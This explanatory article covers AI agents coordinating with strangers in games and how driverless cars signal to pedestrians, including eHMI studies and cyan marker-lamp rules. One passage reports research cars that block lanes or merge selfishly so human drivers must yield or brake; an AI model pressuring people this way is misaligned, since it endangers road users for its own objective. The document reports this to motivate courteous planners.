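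The written rules also taught agents the finesse. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs almost never attempted a finesse without the rules. With the rules, the programs gave the necessary hint at 43 per cent of opportunities, and at 32 per cent of opportunities both partners then played the right cards. Opportunities arose in fewer than one turn in 200, so an agent would have few chances to discover the move by trial and error.

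### Which problems are no longer open

Chirra and colleagues showed that general-purpose models could do far better than the specialised methods in Overcooked V2 and Yokai. Researchers had regarded both as unsolved and expected progress to require new training algorithms. These results also overturn the broader conclusion of Hayler and colleagues, who found earlier in 2026 that language models struggled to coordinate with strangers even in simple tasks. Their experiments used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and gave them only one attempt at writing each program. GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest earlier method in nine of ten settings even with a single attempt, and it usually improved when it could test and revise its programs.

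The models are unlikely to have achieved these results by recalling solutions from their training data. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens or describe the problems they posed. In two newly designed kitchens, its programs averaged 66 and 77 points with strangers, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play agents. The models may still share general assumptions that make their programs compatible, much as people do.

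The specialised methods still have some advantages. Off-belief learning scores higher between unfamiliar partners in Hanabi than the models' programs do, and the hybrids need self-play to match it.

### What bots can't show about people

Chirra and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings. The results also vary with the kind of bot. Off-belief learning scored 19.7 with bots trained on human games but 5.2 with a bot that follows human rules, so a researcher who used only one kind could reach the wrong conclusion.

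Fukushima and Puphal found that bots trained on human games to imitate people kept the conventions people share with the agents but lost the ones only people used, including hints about another card. An agent could therefore score well with such a bot and still misread an experienced player.

Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that direct play between people and AI has to be the final check on their bots. People may forget a rule, get tired or change their play to suit a partner they find strange. In the 2020 experiment with board game players, each person played only one game with each agent, so even live play couldn't show whether people and agents would adapt to each other over time.

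## Should driverless cars have an agreed signal for people on the road?

A pedestrian and a car usually meet once, for a few seconds, so they can't practise together or work out their own signals. Suppose Ana is waiting to cross a street without traffic lights as a car approaches. Either can safely go first if the other waits. If both wait, they lose a little time, and if both go, Ana may be badly hurt. This is a coordination problem like the one at the narrow doorway, except that both going is far worse than both waiting.

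Traffic law settles many of these meetings in advance. When it doesn't, or when Ana doubts the driver will obey it, she has to judge what the car is about to do.

### Slowing, stopping and edging forward

Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on how automated vehicles communicate with people outside them. They report that pedestrians still get most of their information from a vehicle's movement. For example, if a car slows well before a crossing, the driver has probably seen the pedestrian, but if it edges forward, the driver probably means to go.

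A driver can turn such a cue into a signal by exaggerating it, for example by braking earlier than necessary so that Ana notices. Ana and the driver may also work out what they would agree if they could talk, for instance that the car should go first because the road behind it is empty.

A slowing car is harder to read than a stopped one. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) point out in *eHMI for All* that a car may slow down to give way, or because its driver is cautious or unsure. A human driver can show which it is by meeting a pedestrian's eyes or waving them across, but a driverless car can't. Even so, Tran and colleagues cite early trials in which a hidden driver made a car look driverless, and people mostly read its movements as they would any other car's.

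### The car that backed up

A driverless car can find a useful movement without being given a list of signals. Planners for driverless cars traditionally treated other cars as moving obstacles to avoid. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* describes the resulting behaviour as physically safe but defensive and opaque. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead designed the planner to account for how a person would respond to the car. At a junction, their car backed up slightly to get a human driver to go first. Nobody had programmed this movement as a signal, and the planner had no explicit model of communication.

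In simplified form, a traditional planner chooses the action *a* with the highest score *R*(*a*, *h*), where *h* is a fixed prediction of what the person will do. The newer planner maximises *R*(*a*, *h*(*a*)), where the prediction depends on the car's action. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a game between a leader and a follower. The car acts first, and a model trained on examples of human driving predicts the person's response.

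An invented example shows why the car might back up. Suppose the planner scores 10 points if the other driver goes promptly and loses 1 point for reversing. If it assumes a 30 per cent chance that the driver will go whatever the car does, waiting scores 3 and reversing scores 2, so the car waits. If it predicts that reversing would raise the chance to 80 per cent, reversing scores 7 and the car backs up.

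Backing up was a signal in that the planner chose it for its effect on the other driver. But it was hardly an emergent convention, because the car and the driver had not developed its meaning together. The planner relied on how people already respond when a car gives them room. A driver who thought the car was starting to park might have stayed where they were.

Sadigh and colleagues also report that their car behaved less politely in another situation, blocking two lanes to get a driver to move to a third. A car that can predict that people will brake for it has a reason to cut in front of them. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) addressed this by making the planner take the other driver's inconvenience into account. In simulations, the selfish version merged just ahead of a human driver, who had to brake. The courteous version left a larger gap or, when the human was driving faster, slowed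 down and merged behind. Before turning left across the path of an oncoming car, it waited in the middle of the junction for that car to pass.

In later work, the car learned about the particular driver near it. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) simulated a lane that was about to end. The automated car first tested how much space a human driver liked to keep at 20 metres per second, then changed lanes and slowed down to open a gap suited to that driver. A car that had only watched would have had to leave a wider gap and disturb the traffic behind it more. But a driver can't easily tell a test from a real intention. If the automated car moves closer to see how she reacts, she may think it is trying to push her out of the way.

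Researchers still study motion as a signal, as in the hallway experiments with robots, but most of the recent work on signals for driverless cars has been about lights and displays.

### Where researchers agree, and where they don't

An external human–machine interface (eHMI) is a light, display or sound that an automated vehicle uses to signal to people outside it. Researchers and carmakers had proposed 70 designs by 2020, including light strips, text, animated eyes and zebra crossings projected onto the road.

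Tran and colleagues found broad agreement that pedestrians and automated vehicles need some way to interact, and that movement alone can't resolve every ambiguity. The reviews they examined also favour simple messages about what the vehicle is doing or will do, such as "Stopping", over instructions such as "Walk". In some experiments, however, pedestrians preferred direct instructions.

The reviews disagree about whether a vehicle needs an external interface to signal to people on the road. Some researchers think an interface has to replace the social contact that people expect from a driver. Others think the vehicle's movement is usually enough and a display is useful only in particular situations. Researchers also haven't agreed on a medium. Text is clear only to people who can read the language, sound is hard to hear on a noisy street, and vibration works only if the pedestrian is carrying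 a suitable device.

The findings depend partly on the study setting. Virtual-reality experiments tend to find clear benefits from external interfaces, while trials with physical prototypes or hidden drivers produce more varied and sometimes inconclusive results. This may be partly because laboratory studies often record reaction times and accuracy, whereas studies in real traffic often rely on people's ratings.

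Tran and colleagues considered combining the results statistically but decided the studies were too different. Even measures with the same name often meant different things. Their review therefore shows where researchers agree, but not how many seconds a typical light would save or how many accidents it would prevent.

### One light for three kinds of road user

Most experiments have been about pedestrians, who appear in 424 of the 620 publications. Drivers appear in 73 and cyclists in 51. A car can't easily carry a different display for each group, so Colley and colleagues tested whether one light would suit all three.

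Forty people aged 21 to 30 each walked across a street, drove a car with a steering wheel and pedals, and rode a stationary bicycle with a fan blowing air at them, all in virtual reality. The automated car always gave way. In half the scenes, a cyan light band around it pulsed slowly to show this, but the researchers didn't tell participants what the light meant. They also varied whether the scene was empty, had people standing nearby or had someone crossing the participant's path, so each person went through 18 scenes.

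| Measure | Without the light | With the light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Feeling of safety (−3 to 3) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Understanding of the car (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

The ratings improved for all three roles, and Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can work for everyone. But with the light, drivers entered the junction sooner, cyclists entered it later, and pedestrians' timing did not change significantly.

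The traffic rules may explain part of this. The drivers came to a junction where German law required their car, another human-driven car and the automated car each to wait for one of the others. The light gave the driver a way out of this deadlock. The cyclists already had right of way, so they didn't need the light to know who should go first. In two of the three kinds of scene, they looked at the automated car more when it had a light, and they may have slowed down to check what the light meant. An automated car stopped for the pedestrians only after about 18 seconds, with or without a light, so the light may not have been able to save them much time.

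The light also never gave a wrong signal, so the higher trust ratings don't show whether people would notice a mistake. Most participants were students, and none were children or older people.

### Arguments about external interfaces

The loss of eye contact is one of the main arguments for an external interface. When Ana meets a driver's eyes, she learns that he has seen her, perhaps before the car has slowed. Critics reply that she can already learn what she needs from the car's movement, so eye contact needs no replacement. The hidden-driver trials partly support this. But she may be unable to tell from the car's movement that it has detected her until it begins to brake, and an earlier signal could reduce her uncertainty. As with a robot's gaze, the signal should appear only when the sensors have detected her.

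Critics also object that people would have to learn what an abstract light means. A pulsing cyan band could as easily mean that the car is about to move off as that it is stopping. Supporters can reply that people once had to learn turn signals too. Tran and colleagues note that turn signals and brake lights began as optional additions to hand signals, and that regulators gradually standardised their colour and position. Participants in the virtual-reality experiment reported understanding the car better with the light, even though nobody had explained what the light meant. But they saw the car stop every time the light pulsed, and people will have such consistent experience in real traffic only if manufacturers use the same code.

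Over-reliance is a more serious worry, because a successful signal makes it more likely. If the light is right every time Ana crosses, she may stop checking the car's speed. If it is wrong once in 1,000 crossings and she meets ten such cars a day, it would mislead her about once every 100 days, and by then she might be in the habit of trusting it. Supporters argue that a light can also correct people who misjudge a car's movement. Neither side has much evidence about which effect is larger. Only 14 publications in the review examined failures, misleading signals or excessive trust, and only 13 examined how people's responses change as they become familiar with an interface.

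Another difficulty is that everyone nearby can see a light on a car. Ana and Ben may be waiting on opposite sides of the road when the car displays "Walk". The message may be good advice for Ana but dangerous for Ben if a second car is approaching in the lane nearest him. A message about the car's intention, such as "I am stopping", avoids part of this problem because it is true whoever reads it, but Ben could still think the car was stopping for him. Designers could aim signals at particular people, but that complicates the interface, and a street full of cars with separate messages might be harder to understand than a street with no messages.

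Tran and colleagues suggest asking when an interface is useful, for whom and in what form, instead of whether every car needs one. They compare the debate with an earlier one about pedestrian crossings that use sound or vibration. Even organisations of blind people in the United States disagreed about whether these were necessary. The discussion later turned to which junctions should have them and which people they would help. The comparison is useful, but a city can fit a sound to one difficult junction, whereas a car carries its signal everywhere and meets people who have never seen it before.

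### What cars already display

Companies have put only a few of the proposed designs on the road. In 2020, the robotaxi company Waymo used lights in a dome on the roof to display identifiers that helped passengers find their car. By 2023, the dome also displayed symbols to warn that someone was crossing or getting in or out of the car, and messages to alert cyclists that a door was about to open.

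These messages are often about something a car's movement doesn't show. A cyclist can see that a taxi has stopped, but not that a passenger is about to open the door. The dome is therefore a better example of an external interface adding information than a light that repeats what people can already see from the car's braking.

Other companies do much less. Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary turn signals. In China, Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on their cars' movements, as far as public documents show. Earlier projects by Drive.ai and Navya included text, symbols and emoji.

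Mercedes-Benz has used turquoise lamps to show when a car is driving itself. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the company tested them in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. The cars ran Drive Pilot, a system that can take over from a person in the driving seat. Without the lamps, someone outside could see the driver behind the wheel and wrongly assume that the driver was watching the road.

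### The American proposal for cyan lamps

In October 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed rules for lamps of this kind. It had announced earlier that it would amend its lighting standard, FMVSS No. 108, for self-driving vehicles without manual controls. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting* lists the notice as document 2026-21794, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (ADS stands for automated driving system).

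EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

- A car could have four to eight cyan marker lamps, with one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side.
- The lamps would shine steadily and switch on and off together.
- They could be on only while the automated system was driving and nobody inside had to watch the road.

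Manufacturers could choose whether to fit the lamps. NHTSA thinks a shared signal may help people recognise how a car is operating, but it has not quantified any safety benefit and says it has too little information to require the lamps. The evidence in the 2026 review supports this caution. It shows that people often like external interfaces in virtual reality, but it does not show that marker lamps prevent collisions.

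A rule could leave cyan lamps optional but require every manufacturer that fits them to use them in the same way, so that people have only one code to learn. Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to prevent a patchwork of designs that could confuse or distract other drivers. The public could comment until 25 November, and the agency may need several more months to reach a decision.

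### European and Chinese rules

European countries base many of their vehicle standards on United Nations regulations, and a UN regulation on marker lamps is still being drafted. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a working draft from an international group of lighting experts, covers blue-green lamps on vehicles that have them but doesn't make them compulsory. It also tentatively states that countries could still prohibit their use. A car might therefore have to switch off its lamps at a border, and a pedestrian on the other side couldn't conclude from an unlit lamp that a person was driving.

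According to a separate proposal made the same day, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), the lamps would make automated vehicles more acceptable, help the police enforce traffic rules and let emergency vehicles pass more smoothly. Like the American draft, the proposal rules out flashing. But it would let a marker lamp turn off on the side where a turn signal is operating, while the American draft requires all the lamps to switch on and off together. Manufacturers would have to resolve this seemingly small difference before they could use one design everywhere.

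China issued a draft national standard for marker lamps in 2023 but had not finalized it when Tran and colleagues did their review. Singapore was the only country they found with a law in force specifically for automated vehicles that let the authorities require external signals during trials.

### Who is driving, and what will the car do?

A marker lamp shows Ana who is driving, but she also needs to know whether the car will stop. Suppose one car in five at her crossing drives itself. The automated cars give way to pedestrians 90 per cent of the time and human drivers 60 per cent. (These figures are invented.) Without any lamps, she should expect an approaching car to give way

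(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.66, or 66 per cent of the time.

If she sees a lit marker lamp, she should raise her estimate that the car will stop to 90 per cent. But the lamp is also lit on the one automated car in ten that won't stop, so it can't help her identify that car. A light that came on only when a car was giving way could help her do so.

If only half of the automated cars had marker lamps, a car without one would have a 63 per cent chance of giving way, so the absence of a lamp would hardly change Ana's estimate. This is an important weakness of an optional signal, even if a regulator defines precisely what the signal means when it is on.

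Marker lamps can still be useful because they show people which other cues to trust. If a car is driving itself, a nod from the person behind the wheel is no evidence that it will stop. A police officer may also need to know whether that person or the automated system is in control. But people who recognise an automated car may take advantage of it. Researchers have recorded people deliberately obstructing such cars, and a lamp would make the cars easier to identify.

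A light that means "I am giving way" commits the car to staying put while Ana crosses, so a mistake could be much more dangerous than with a marker lamp, which shows only that the car is in automated mode. A regulator could therefore reasonably approve the marker lamp first, even though the giving-way light would help Ana more.

The choice of colour may cause confusion later. Researchers have often used cyan lights to show that a car is giving way, as in the 2026 virtual-reality experiment, but the American draft would use cyan to show that a car is driving itself. Someone who had learned the researchers' code might see a steady cyan lamp on an approaching robotaxi and step out in front of it. The difference between steady and pulsing light may not prevent this, particularly if they only glance at the car.

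The draft also bars manufacturers from adding cyan lights along the body, which would rule out the experiment's pulsing band. If regulators later adopt a signal for giving way, they should use a colour or shape that people can't easily confuse with a marker lamp. They should also require the car to be braking before it shows the signal, so that the light helps people understand the braking and is never a substitute for it.
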